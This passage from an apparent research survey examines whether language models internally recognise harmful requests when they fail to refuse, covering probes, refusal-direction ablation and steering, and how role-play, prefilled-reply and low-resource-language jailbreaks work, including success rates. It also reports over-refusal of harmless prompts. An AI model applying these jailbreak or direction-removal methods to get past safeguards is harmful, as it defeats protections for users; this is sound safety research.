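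Much of the detector's apparent advantage may therefore come from catching refusals that the rule missed. But the audit sampled from all answered requests, not just those the detector had flagged. Mishra and colleagues also read the openings of 12 flagged replies, and three or four appeared to comply in full. In a few of these cases, the model may have recognised the request as harmful without refusing, or nearly refused before complying.

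The audit matters for any claim that a model "knew" a request was harmful and answered anyway, because there may be no failure to explain if most of the supposed answers contain no harmful help. In the comparison at the last token of the request, though, better labels would make Latent Guard look worse, because they would raise the model's refusal rate above 32%, while Latent Guard catches only 23%.

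### Easy and hard negatives

A probe learns whatever best separates the two sets of examples used to train it. Researchers often take the harmful examples from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sets are easy to separate because they differ in topic, tone and style as well as in harm.

Llorente-Saguer (2026) reports in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that every AdvBench request ends with a full stop and almost no Alpaca instruction does. A classifier that used only the final punctuation achieved an AUROC above 0.99, so he removed the punctuation before training his probes. Other differences, such as length, are harder to remove. Balani and Panda (2026) found in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* that length alone separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC of 0.688.

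Hard negatives, which are legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones, reduce these clues. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses 450 pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic. For example, one person might want to analyse a malicious program after an attack, and another might want to adapt it for a new attack. Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed every pair by hand.

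He trained a probe on AdvBench and Alpaca for each of five models, and set its threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful requests in a separate sample. He then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the pairs. The table shows results for the main set of 70 pairs. The ordinary test used AdvBench for harmful requests and XSTest for harmless ones.

| Model | AUROC, ordinary test | AUROC, matched pairs | Harmful requests flagged, of 70 | Harmless partners flagged, of 70 | XSTest prompts flagged, of 250 |
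|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 | 0 |

The probes detected nearly every harmful request, but they would also have blocked most people doing legitimate work on the same topics. Testing on XSTest did not reveal this problem because its harmless prompts, despite containing alarming words, were still easy to distinguish from AdvBench requests.

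The probes still scored the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs. But scores also vary by topic. If the harmful and harmless requests about malware score 9 and 8, and those about fraud score 6 and 5, every pair is in the right order, but no single threshold separates harmful from harmless. When Schwarz chose new thresholds using some of the pairs and tested them on the rest, the two error rates still averaged 23% to 33%.

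Other kinds of classifier trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca examples instead missed many harmful requests. They caught only 20% to 67% of them, and flagged no more than 21% of the harmless partners.

The results improved greatly when Schwarz trained classifiers on the matched pairs. In the three models he tried, they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. Classifiers trained on the main set also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two of the other sets. The activations therefore contained enough information to distinguish harmful requests from legitimate ones, but the original probes had learned a different boundary.

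It is less clear that this information goes beyond the wording. A word-frequency classifier trained on the matched pairs reached 0.955, and adding the activations did not improve on text classifiers. The pairs still contained verbal clues, because different requests have to be worded differently. A language model's labels matched 94% of Schwarz's labels for individual requests, but it rated only 72% of the pairs as similar in form.

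Activations did have an advantage over words when the classifiers were trained without matched pairs. With AdvBench and Alpaca as training data, the word-based classifiers fell to between 0.535 and 0.567, little better than guessing, while the probes stayed above 0.70. The probes must have picked up something more general than individual words, though it could have been the topic as well as the harm.

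Training on hard negatives does not fully solve the problem, because a probe that learns to discount one misleading cue can still be misled by another. Mishra and colleagues trained probes on 2,000 examples of each kind, including many harmless requests that sound harmful. These probes were very good at ignoring violent words in harmless requests. But with the threshold set on harmless requests containing such words, they flagged at least 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrapping, while the models refused only 4%.

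Balani and Panda found a similar limit across languages. Probes trained on XSTest-style prompts in English had an AUROC of 0.997 on English prompts but did much worse in languages with little training data.

### One harmfulness direction or several?

Llorente-Saguer studied 12 small models from four families. Each family had a base model without chat training, a version trained to follow instructions and a version with the refusal direction removed. A direction computed from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples separated the two kinds of request with an average AUROC of 0.982. Removing the refusal direction changed the AUROC by no more than 0.003.

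The signal therefore does not depend on a model's ability to refuse, and it exists before safety training. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that the harmfulness signal changed very little when they trained models to accept harmful instructions. But Llorente-Saguer's examples came from the same kind of source as those that misled the probes in Schwarz's adaptation of the method. The signal that remains after refusal is removed could be recognition of dangerous topics, which a base model would learn from ordinary text.

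The direction also depends on how researchers extract it. Llorente-Saguer computed one direction from the highest value of each activation across the request and another from the final token before the reply. In the same layer of the same model, the two were 73° apart on average, where 0° would mean the same direction and 90° nothing in common. Removing the final-token direction greatly weakened detection at that token, but changed AUROC by no more than 0.02 when he used the highest values across the request. He concludes that the direction a probe finds is specific to the method and is not necessarily the feature the model uses.

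One common argument for treating harmfulness and refusal as separate is that their directions in a model's internal states are far apart. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that the two directions in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, have a cosine of only 0.16, or an angle of about 81°. However, researchers usually compute the two directions at different tokens, so the angle might partly reflect the choice of tokens. Tests that compare each reading with the model's behaviour, such as the cross-model test, give better evidence of two separate signals.

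### Reading more of the text

A judgment about a request might not be concentrated at one token. Some detectors combine readings from a whole conversation, which gives cues another way to mislead them. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors for requests about biological and chemical weapons. Earlier methods gave most weight to a few high-scoring tokens, so a technical term could trigger a false alarm in a legitimate expert discussion. These false alarms occurred even when the training data included many harmless scientific conversations.

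Their detector instead averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and requires the eight highest-scoring windows to support the verdict together. They report that this improved detection at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55%. They also tested probes built for the original models on versions fine-tuned to communicate in ciphers. The probes still worked, with an AUROC of about 0.99, even though the cipher hid the usual spelling of alarming words. A detector that relied only on spelling should have failed, so these probes were probably detecting something about the decoded content.

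Adding text after a request can change how well a probe classifies it. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, appended a short instruction asking the model to classify the message, then read the activations at the end of the instruction. They trained probes on several collections of prompts and tested them on others. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to label messages as malicious or benign raised the probes' AUROC by 3.8 points, and asking it to label them "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, raised it by 3.6 points.

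The improvement therefore came mainly from asking for a classification rather than from mentioning harm. David and Fomin don't claim that their probes read harmfulness itself. Their result also means that a failed probe is weak evidence that a model can't recognise something, because the same model may represent a distinction more clearly when instructed to classify the input.

### What "the model knows" can mean

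When a probe succeeds, researchers often say that the model knows a request is harmful. In the weakest sense, this means that a classifier trained on labelled examples can detect harm from the model's activations. A classifier trained on the text of the requests can often do as well, so the probe's ability to identify harm may come mostly from the labels.

The best evidence that probing activations improves on classifying embeddings comes from persuasive requests. With 2,000 examples of each kind, the linear probe that Mishra and colleagues trained kept its accuracy under persuasive framing, while the embedding classifiers did not. Its AUROC was 0.11 higher than the comparable embedding classifier's, and it was higher in all 15 models. The models' activations contain information that could help them resist persuasion, although the models refused only 5% of the persuasive requests. But the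 probe needed thousands of labels to find this information, and the models may never have used it to form a judgment.

To claim that a model recognised the harm in a particular request and answered anyway, a researcher also needs to show that the probe's score stays low on harmless requests in the same form. When Mishra and colleagues set the same probe's threshold on ordinary harmless prompts, it flagged 72% of the persuasive requests and 79% of the harmful jailbreaks that models had answered. Many of these flags could have been responses to the unusual wording rather than signs that the model recognised harm, because the probe also flagged 35% of the harmless reworded requests.

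Even a probe that passed this check would show only that the information is present, not that the model's refusals depend on it. A developer could still use the information to build a separate detector.

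## What happens when the internal signals are changed

If the harmful requests in a test set were longer than the harmless ones, a probe could predict refusals from length, even if the model ignored length when it refused. Steering avoids this problem because the text stays the same. If the reply changes, the cause is either the signal that researchers altered or something else that the alteration disturbed.

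Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, shows how easily the second possibility can mislead. The paper studies prefilled replies, a jailbreak in which the attacker writes the first few words of the model's reply and the model continues from there. Kwon replaced the activations at the start of the reply with the average for either harmful or harmless requests, and the model refused every time in both cases. Both replacements had disrupted the attacker's opening, so the refusals were not evidence of a response to harm. For this reason, researchers often repeat an intervention with a random direction of the same size, and check what the intervention does to harmless requests.

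### The refusal direction

The standard experiment comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They recorded the activations of 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, then subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = *μ* − *ν*

Here *μ* is the average activation for the harmful instructions and *ν* is the average for the harmless ones, both taken at the same layer and token. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1). Then *r* would be (2, 0). Adding *r* would raise the first number by 2. Removing the direction of *r* would set the first number to 0 for every request and leave the second unchanged.

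Arditi and colleagues calculated the direction *r* at every layer and at each of the fixed tokens between the request and the reply, then kept the version that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing *r* greatly reduced these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless instructions. Removing *r* barely changed their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the drop in refusals was not because the models had stopped working.

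Refusal therefore depends on this direction, but the direction might represent either harm or the plan to refuse, since the two occurred together in these instructions. In one example, Gemma 7B was asked for three benefits of yoga and, with the direction added, refused because yoga could be dangerous. Adding the direction may have led the model to classify yoga as harmful, or it may have triggered the refusal directly, and the model then generated a reason to fit.

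*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compares refusals on safety grounds with refusals where the model lacks the knowledge to answer. In a matched pair of prompts, adding a safety direction shifted the stated reasons toward safety, and adding a knowledge direction shifted them toward not knowing. Steering can therefore produce the stated reason as well as the refusal, which makes the yoga explanation look like weak evidence of a judgment.

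The direction that Arditi and colleagues found is not the only one that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose mixtures also controlled refusal. A direction can therefore control refusal without being the one the model normally relies on.

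Wollschläger and colleagues also found that changing one direction can alter the effect of another, even when the two are perpendicular. A wide angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions is therefore weak evidence that refusal does not depend on harmfulness.

### Asking the model about harm

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed another way to tell the two apart. Their reply-inversion test follows the request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Adding the harmfulness direction should therefore push the model towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction should push it towards "No".

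The slides for the paper give one example of each kind.

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| Making a bomb | "Certainly" | Reversed: "No" | "No" |

When the model was asked whether baking a cake could cause harm, adding the harmfulness direction made it say yes. Without that question, adding the same direction made models refuse harmless requests. A changed judgment of the request would explain both results, whereas a general push towards agreeing or towards refusing would explain only one.

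Adding the refusal direction left the answer about the cake at "No", but a direction with no effect would have given the same result. For the bomb request, it changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No", which literally means that the request is harmless. It is more likely that the direction favours words of refusal, whatever they mean in context, than that it made the model judge the request harmless.

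A reader of the online write-up questioned whether this was refusal, since answering "No" to a question is different from declining to answer it. If the direction mostly produced "No", the reader argued, it had not made the model refuse, which could undermine the claim that it controls refusal. The researchers replied that they had counted "No" as refusal in this test because the prompt allowed only two answers. They said "refusal direction" was mainly a functional name for something fairly shallow that makes refusal words more likely. They left open whether models represent the idea of declining to answer, and expected mixed results without a prompt that dictated the two answers.

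*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) reports a similar contrast in models that write out their reasoning, with replies that look more like real refusals. During a classification task, subtracting a compliance direction made the models reply that they could not assist, while subtracting a direction for perceived harmfulness made them answer that the item was safe.

The reply-inversion result does not hold for every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, by Reblitz-Richardson, reports a similar test on two models. Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgments and seemed to reverse 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But in a stricter version of the test, with a random direction of the same size for comparison, adding the harmfulness direction reversed none of Llama's judgments and pushed its answers towards "safe". The causal evidence that this direction carries a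 judgment of harm therefore comes from only a few models, and even in Qwen most judgments did not change.

### Making ambiguous prompts look harmful

If refusal depends on recognition, making a model recognise harm in a harmless prompt should make it refuse. Wu and colleagues tried this while testing their hypothesis that recognition and refusal become independent in a model's deeper layers.

They first switched off the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) most involved in refusal. They then trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests using the remaining activity, and used the result as a recognition direction. They steered three intact models along this direction on 100 prompts that could be read as innocent or sinister, such as one about how to silence someone.

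| Model | Read as harmful before steering | Read as harmful after steering | Of these, refused | Of these, answered with a warning | Of these, answered without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 42 | 4 | 38 | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 27 | 74 | 69 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 96 | 90 | 6 | 0 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that recognition and refusal are separable, but the results for Mistral and Qwen better support the view that recognition leads to refusal. Neither model refused any of the prompts it recognised as harmful before steering, but each refused more than nine in ten of them afterwards. This happened even though the recognition and refusal directions are almost perpendicular in the models' deeper layers, which illustrates that the angle between two directions is a poor guide to whether one affects the other.

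Only Llama fits what Wu and colleagues call "knowing without acting", and its replies may not have been failures. Half of the prompts asked for a story or description, and steering turned a calm scene by the water into a grim one, which a model would not normally need to refuse to write. Wu and colleagues explain the replies similarly, saying that the prompts broke no rule.

In another test, researchers kept the refusal-related attention heads switched off and strengthened the recognition signal by a factor of up to 20. The output became more toxic, but the model never refused. This shows that recognition cannot produce a refusal without those heads, though an intact model might have refused.

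A model can refuse a request that contains nothing harmful. When Wu and colleagues added their refusal direction to harmless prompts from Alpaca, refusals rose from 0% to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* finds, by deleting weights instead of changing activations, that the ability to write harmful content is separate from the ability to recognise and explain it. A small set of weights supports the writing of many kinds of harmful content. A model could therefore lose much of its ability to write harmful text and still say what is wrong with it.

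### How much moral content refusal uses

A model may represent a lot about right and wrong without using it to decide what to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3-7B with pairs of similar requests that led to opposite moral judgments. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other, but only along directions that represent moral content, such as what distinguishes moral stories from neutral text, and then measured the change in two readings, one for refusal and one for moral judgment.

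The table shows how much of the effect of copying the full activations remained when the copy included only some of these directions.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgment | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Adding more moral directions kept increasing the effect on judgment, while the effect on refusal stopped growing after three. Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as the effect of copying all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 uses a narrow harm signal and does not use most of the wider moral content that judgment uses.

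The experiment had only 42 pairs, and the 95% interval for the difference between the effects on judgment and refusal included zero (−0.07 to 0.39). It also measured movement along the refusal direction rather than actual refusals. Counting refusals would have worked poorly with OLMo-3, which refused only about 17% of even the most severe requests in a related test of harmful intent.

Other model families gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions had about the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgment (0.79), and the harm direction alone had a smaller effect on refusal (0.59). Removing Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions made almost no difference. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction barely affected these judgments. Qwen2.5-7B seemed to use more than the narrow harm signal, but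 19 pairs were too few to show how much more.

Reblitz-Richardson reported only a correlation between the refusal and harm directions in GPT-OSS-20B. Inserting written reasoning, however, did change the model's refusals. It refused all seven harmless requests tried when the inserted reasoning treated them as harmful. Reasoning that excused the request stopped the model from refusing six of the ten harmful requests it had previously refused.

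The OLMo-3 result makes it harder to distinguish failing to recognise harm from recognising it without refusing. The model might represent a request as wrong in a way that affects its moral judgments, while the narrower signal that refusal depends on stays low. Whether the model "recognised" the harm would then depend on which signal a researcher measured.

Outside safety, models can also have a usable internal signal that a question has no valid answer and still answer it. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) examines mathematical and coding questions of this kind, which models often answer anyway. A direction in the models' activations separates these questions from answerable ones, but it is nearly perpendicular to the direction for refusing harmful requests. Steering along the first direction changed how often the models' replies acknowledged the problem, while steering along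 random directions did not.

### How different jailbreaks act

Chua and colleagues measured the harmfulness and refusal signals in Llama-3.1-8B under three types of jailbreak, and found similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B. The table also includes prefilled replies, which Kwon studied. The last column gives the explanation of failure that best fits the evidence.

| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal at the request | Refusal signal before the reply | Best-fitting account |
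|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | Stays high | Falls | Recognition without action |
| Rewriting | Falls | Stays active | Missed recognition or cue reading |
| Request recast as code | Falls | Falls | Missed recognition, at least at first |
| Prefilled reply | Unchanged | Unchanged | Recognition without action |

Chowdhury, Chang and Li studied role play in more detail in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*. They put harmful requests and matched harmless ones into the same four role-play settings. The models refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests without role play, depending on the model and test set, and 0% to 10% with it.

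They then compared the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and measured what fraction of the original difference remained under role play. When role play stopped the model from refusing, the fraction was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that introduce the reply. When the model still refused, the fraction at those later tokens was 0.26 to 0.30.

The role-play setting can't explain the difference that remained at the request, because the harmless requests were in the same setting. Vocabulary still could, since a harmful request and its harmless partner must differ in some words. The drop before the reply is harder to interpret because activations at that point partly reflect what the model is about to do. A weak signal there could be a sign of the decision to comply instead of its cause.

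Steering provides some evidence that the signal before the reply matters. Adding back what role play had removed restored refusal, and did so in every case at the best settings. But Chowdhury and colleagues tested this on the same requests they had used to calculate the change. They tested other interventions on separate requests. One of these, which shifted activations towards their average without the fictional scenario, also increased refusals of harmful requests, but it raised refusals of harmless ones by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Since Gemma then refused most harmless requests, the intervention probably just made it refuse more, without making refusal depend on harm again.

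Rewriting had almost the opposite effect in the experiment by Chua and colleagues. The harm signal fell below zero, as expected if the models failed to recognise the harm, but the refusal signal stayed active. The models still answered, which is puzzling and suggests that something not captured by these two measurements affects the decision.

The fall in the harm signal is also ambiguous. Chua and colleagues calculated their harmfulness direction by comparing AdvBench requests with ordinary conversations, so it may partly measure how bluntly a request is worded, as the harm reading did in the guard model that Karne steered.

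While the models were writing their harmful replies, the harm and refusal signals became strong again under role play and rewriting, and returned more weakly with code. The models kept writing anyway. Kwon's experiments suggest why recognising harm at that stage may be too late.

### Why a prefilled reply works

When an attacker writes the opening of a model's reply, that text comes after the request, so it cannot change the activations that the model computed while reading the request. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an agreeable opening reduced refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The harmful requests that the model answered scored an average of 0.975 on a harm probe, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. On the larger Phi-3-medium (14 billion parameters), the attack reduced refusals from 100% to 15%.

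If the probe measures recognition, this is the clearest example of a model recognising harm without refusing. The steering results support that interpretation. When Kwon added the harm direction to the request, nothing changed, as we would expect if the model had already recognised the harm. Adding it during the reply restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions.

In one version of the experiment, adding the harm direction to the first half of the reply restored 42% of refusals, but adding it to the second half restored only 6%, even at double strength. Chua and colleagues studied different attacks, but there too, a harm signal that returns partway through a reply may come too late to change it.

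A broader change worked better than the harm direction alone. Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when the attack succeeded, then added it early in the reply. On requests not used to calculate the average, refusals rose from almost none to 74%, while adding a random direction restored none. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The information needed for fairly selective refusal was therefore available, but no single direction that Kwon tried captured it.

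The agreeable opening seems to work mainly because language models tend to continue a text as it began. To test this, Kwon blocked the model from attending to the opening while it wrote the early part of its reply. In a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B without safety training, this reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had no effect. This version had no trained refusal for the attack to suppress, so the opening must have worked largely through ordinary text prediction, which fits the idea of competing objectives.

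Recognition still had some influence on refusal when the pressure was weaker. With a less committal opening, the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. It was more likely to refuse requests with higher harm scores (AUROC 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer). The model seems to have needed a stronger harm signal to refuse under pressure, as if the opening had raised its threshold.

Kwon also checked whether the model was responding to alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every AdvBench request in the test, whether or not it contained a word from a list of alarming terms. It also refused 59% of harmless XSTest prompts that sound alarming, compared with 8% of ordinary harmless prompts. Alarming words therefore affected how it treated harmless prompts, but a simple keyword rule can't explain why it refused harmful requests that lacked them. The model could still have been responding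 to other cues in the wording, because AdvBench requests can be blunt without using any of the listed words.

This check also led Kwon to withdraw an earlier conclusion that refusal depended on something separate from harm. That conclusion was based on XSTest, where the directions for harm and refusal had a cosine of only about 0.1. But XSTest contains many harmless prompts that the model refuses because they sound alarming, and these mistaken refusals had lowered the cosine.

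### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

A single explanation may not fit every jailbreak of the same type. The same role play might work differently for a request about violence than for one about hacking. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) therefore looks for the internal changes that would make one particular jailbreak fail.

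One method compares a harmful request that the model refuses with a jailbreak version that it answers. It copies one interpretable feature at one token from the refused version into the jailbreak version. The feature chosen is the one estimated to bring the model's first word closest to a refusal. The method repeats this step until the model refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B, this took an average of six changes, while earlier methods often failed even after 20.

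In the early layers, the changes that best restored refusal were at the tokens of the request. In later layers, they were almost all at punctuation and the fixed tokens after the request. This is consistent with a judgment that forms while the model reads the request and later feeds into the decision whether to refuse. But changes that restore refusal may not reverse what the jailbreak did. The model might refuse because they strengthened a different signal, just as adding the refusal direction can make it refuse a question about yoga.

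Most of these experiments used open models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, and the most detailed ones covered only one or two models. Larger models may connect recognition to refusal differently. The evidence is also stronger for some types of jailbreak than for others. For prefilled replies, Kwon changed the harm signal at the position of the request and found no effect on refusal. For rewritten requests, none of these studies ran the equivalent test with a bluntness direction as a control, so they cannot distinguish a failure to recognise harm from cue reading.

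## The same request in different languages

A harmful request translated from English into Zulu has the same aim and is just as blunt. But Zulu is a low-resource language, meaning that little text in it is available for training, so a model has been trained on far less Zulu than English and probably on few Zulu examples of refusal. If refusal depends on recognition, models should refuse less often in languages where they are worse at recognising harm.

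The experiment has two weaknesses. Machine translation can change what a request asks for, and a model's command of the language may be too poor for it to give a harmful answer even when it does not refuse.

### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate the 520 requests in AdvBench into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4, translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. The table shows English and six of the 12 languages.

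| Language | Engaged with the request | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |

The paper reports a headline success rate of 79%, counting a request as successful if GPT-4 engaged with it in at least one of the four low-resource languages. No single language exceeded 53%.

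GPT-4 refused only 5% of the Hmong requests, but two thirds of its replies in Hmong were unclear. Across the low-resource languages, unclear replies included repetitive nonsense, translations of the request into English and a reading of "script" as a theatre script. The low refusal rate in Hmong may therefore reflect poor comprehension more than weak safeguards. GPT-4 gave relevant answers to more than half of the Zulu requests, which is better evidence that it could understand requests it did not refuse. Yong and colleagues attributed the attack's success to mismatched generalisation, but acknowledged that they had shown how the attack worked and not why.

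### Later commercial models

Translation alone now gets harmful answers from commercial models much less often. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, sent 47 harmful requests in four African languages to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili. In 2023, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83% of Kiswahili requests from the same test collection.

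Jailbreaks spread over several messages succeeded much more often, but they worked best in English. The average success rate was 73% in English, 62% in Kiswahili and 46% in isiXhosa, where models more often gave irrelevant or garbled replies. When native speakers improved the translations and carried on the conversations themselves, the isiXhosa rate rose to 58%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. However, the speakers also adapted their messages to the model's replies, and human testers raised the English rate by 15 points even though no translation was involved.

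Other recent tests also found that the gap is small in well-supported languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human labels, found that safeguards in other languages tended to be slightly weaker than in English. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) translated either the part of a request that asks for something or the part that names the harmful act. Which part they translated changed GPT-5.4-mini's refusal rate by less than two points in both Chinese and Spanish, but changed Mistral Small 4's by 13.7 points in Spanish.

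Larger gaps appear in less-supported languages, though the measurements are weaker. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The test used only 14 requests per language. The English requests were direct, while the others were placed in a cultural or historical setting, and this softer wording could explain part of the drop in refusals. The test also detected refusals mainly by looking for English phrases, so it could count a refusal written in Yoruba as an answer.

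*AfriGuard* (2026) shows how much measured refusal rates depend on the evaluator. With a standard evaluator, models rarely refused unsafe prompts in most of the ten African languages tested, and refused the same prompts more often in English. AfriGuard's own evaluator found more refusals in the African languages, perhaps partly because it could process longer texts without truncating them. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026 in low-resource languages.

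### Does the refusal direction carry over?

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful requests and harmless Alpaca instructions into 13 languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset. The open model Llama-3.1-8B answered 2% of the harmful requests in English, 25% in Japanese and 83% in Yoruba.

They then computed a refusal direction from English requests and removed it while the models processed requests in the other languages. The models answered harmful requests far more often in every language. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well, so the models seem to use much the same internal mechanism to refuse in all of these languages.

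Wang and colleagues suggest that refusal fails in some languages because the model separates harmful from harmless requests less clearly in them. Their measure of separation, in which a higher value means more distinct groups, only partly supports this. In Llama, it was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, yet Llama answered only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, the language with the lowest value of the three.

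PolyRefuse included only one clearly low-resource language, Yoruba, so Ivanova (2026) added three more in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* and tested Qwen2.5-14B. Without any intervention, the model answered 5% of harmful requests in English.

| Language | Answered, no intervention | Answered, English direction removed | Answered, English direction added | English requests answered after removing this language's direction |
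|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 100% | 1% | 93% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 98% | 41% | 6% |
| Tajik | 92% | 99% | 43% | 33% |

The English direction affects refusal in all three languages, but the Bashkir direction has almost no effect on refusal in English. One possible reason is that the model answers most harmful requests written in Bashkir, so the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may contain little about refusal. The choice of layer may also matter, because Ivanova measured activations for every language at layer 30, while the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one at around layers 35 to 40.

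Adding the English direction more than halved the share of Tajik requests that the model answered, so the model can refuse in Tajik. But refusals produced by steering do not show whether it recognised any harm.

### A weaker signal in low-resource languages

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether models recognise the harm in requests they fail to refuse. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and sorted these by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Ten high-resource languages had more than 1% each, and six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) had less than 0.1%.

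Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. In Amharic, Qwen refused harmful requests about as rarely as harmless ones (4.4% and 5.4%).

To look for a remaining signal, Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction using only the high-resource languages. A request's score is how far its activations lie along that direction:

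*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *v*

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations at the final token, and *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1. In most languages, the score separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.85. Even the lowest AUROC was well above chance, so a complete loss of the signal can't explain the missing refusals.

However, harmful requests did score lower in low-resource languages. Adding the direction to the activations restored many refusals, but Qwen needed a larger addition in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues conclude that the models usually represent the harm but do not act on it.

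Their title puts this too strongly. As in the earlier threshold example, a lower score with a fairly high AUROC could as easily mean that the model only partly recognises harmful requests as that it recognises them but fails to act.

Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% in high-resource languages to almost 10% in low-resource ones. This is another reason to doubt that the models had only become less likely to refuse, which would have lowered this rate. However, measurement error could account for much of the rise. When people checked 600 replies in low-resource languages, they found that the judge model had labelled about 7% of the actual answers as refusals.

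### Repairing refusal with a few examples

Aziz and colleagues used the surviving signal to restore refusals without retraining the model. Their method has four steps:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages, and find the ten main directions along which these vary. Each request's activations then reduce to ten numbers.
2. Train a small classifier on these numbers, using examples from the high-resource languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
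3. Choose the classifier's threshold using the same examples.
4. When a new request arrives, add the pooled harmfulness direction at one layer if the classifier labels the request harmful, and remove it otherwise.

The method calculates the amount to add from scores in the high-resource languages. It takes the score that a quarter of harmful requests exceed and subtracts the score that a quarter of harmless requests fall below. If those scores were 8 and 1, the method would add 7. Adding this amount moves a weak harmful signal towards the range where the model normally refuses.

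The table gives averages over the six low-resource languages. The last two columns show the harmful requests that the model answered, split by whether the classifier had labelled them harmless or harmful.

| Model | Harmful refused, before → after | Harmless refused, before → after | Still answered: labelled harmless | Still answered: labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
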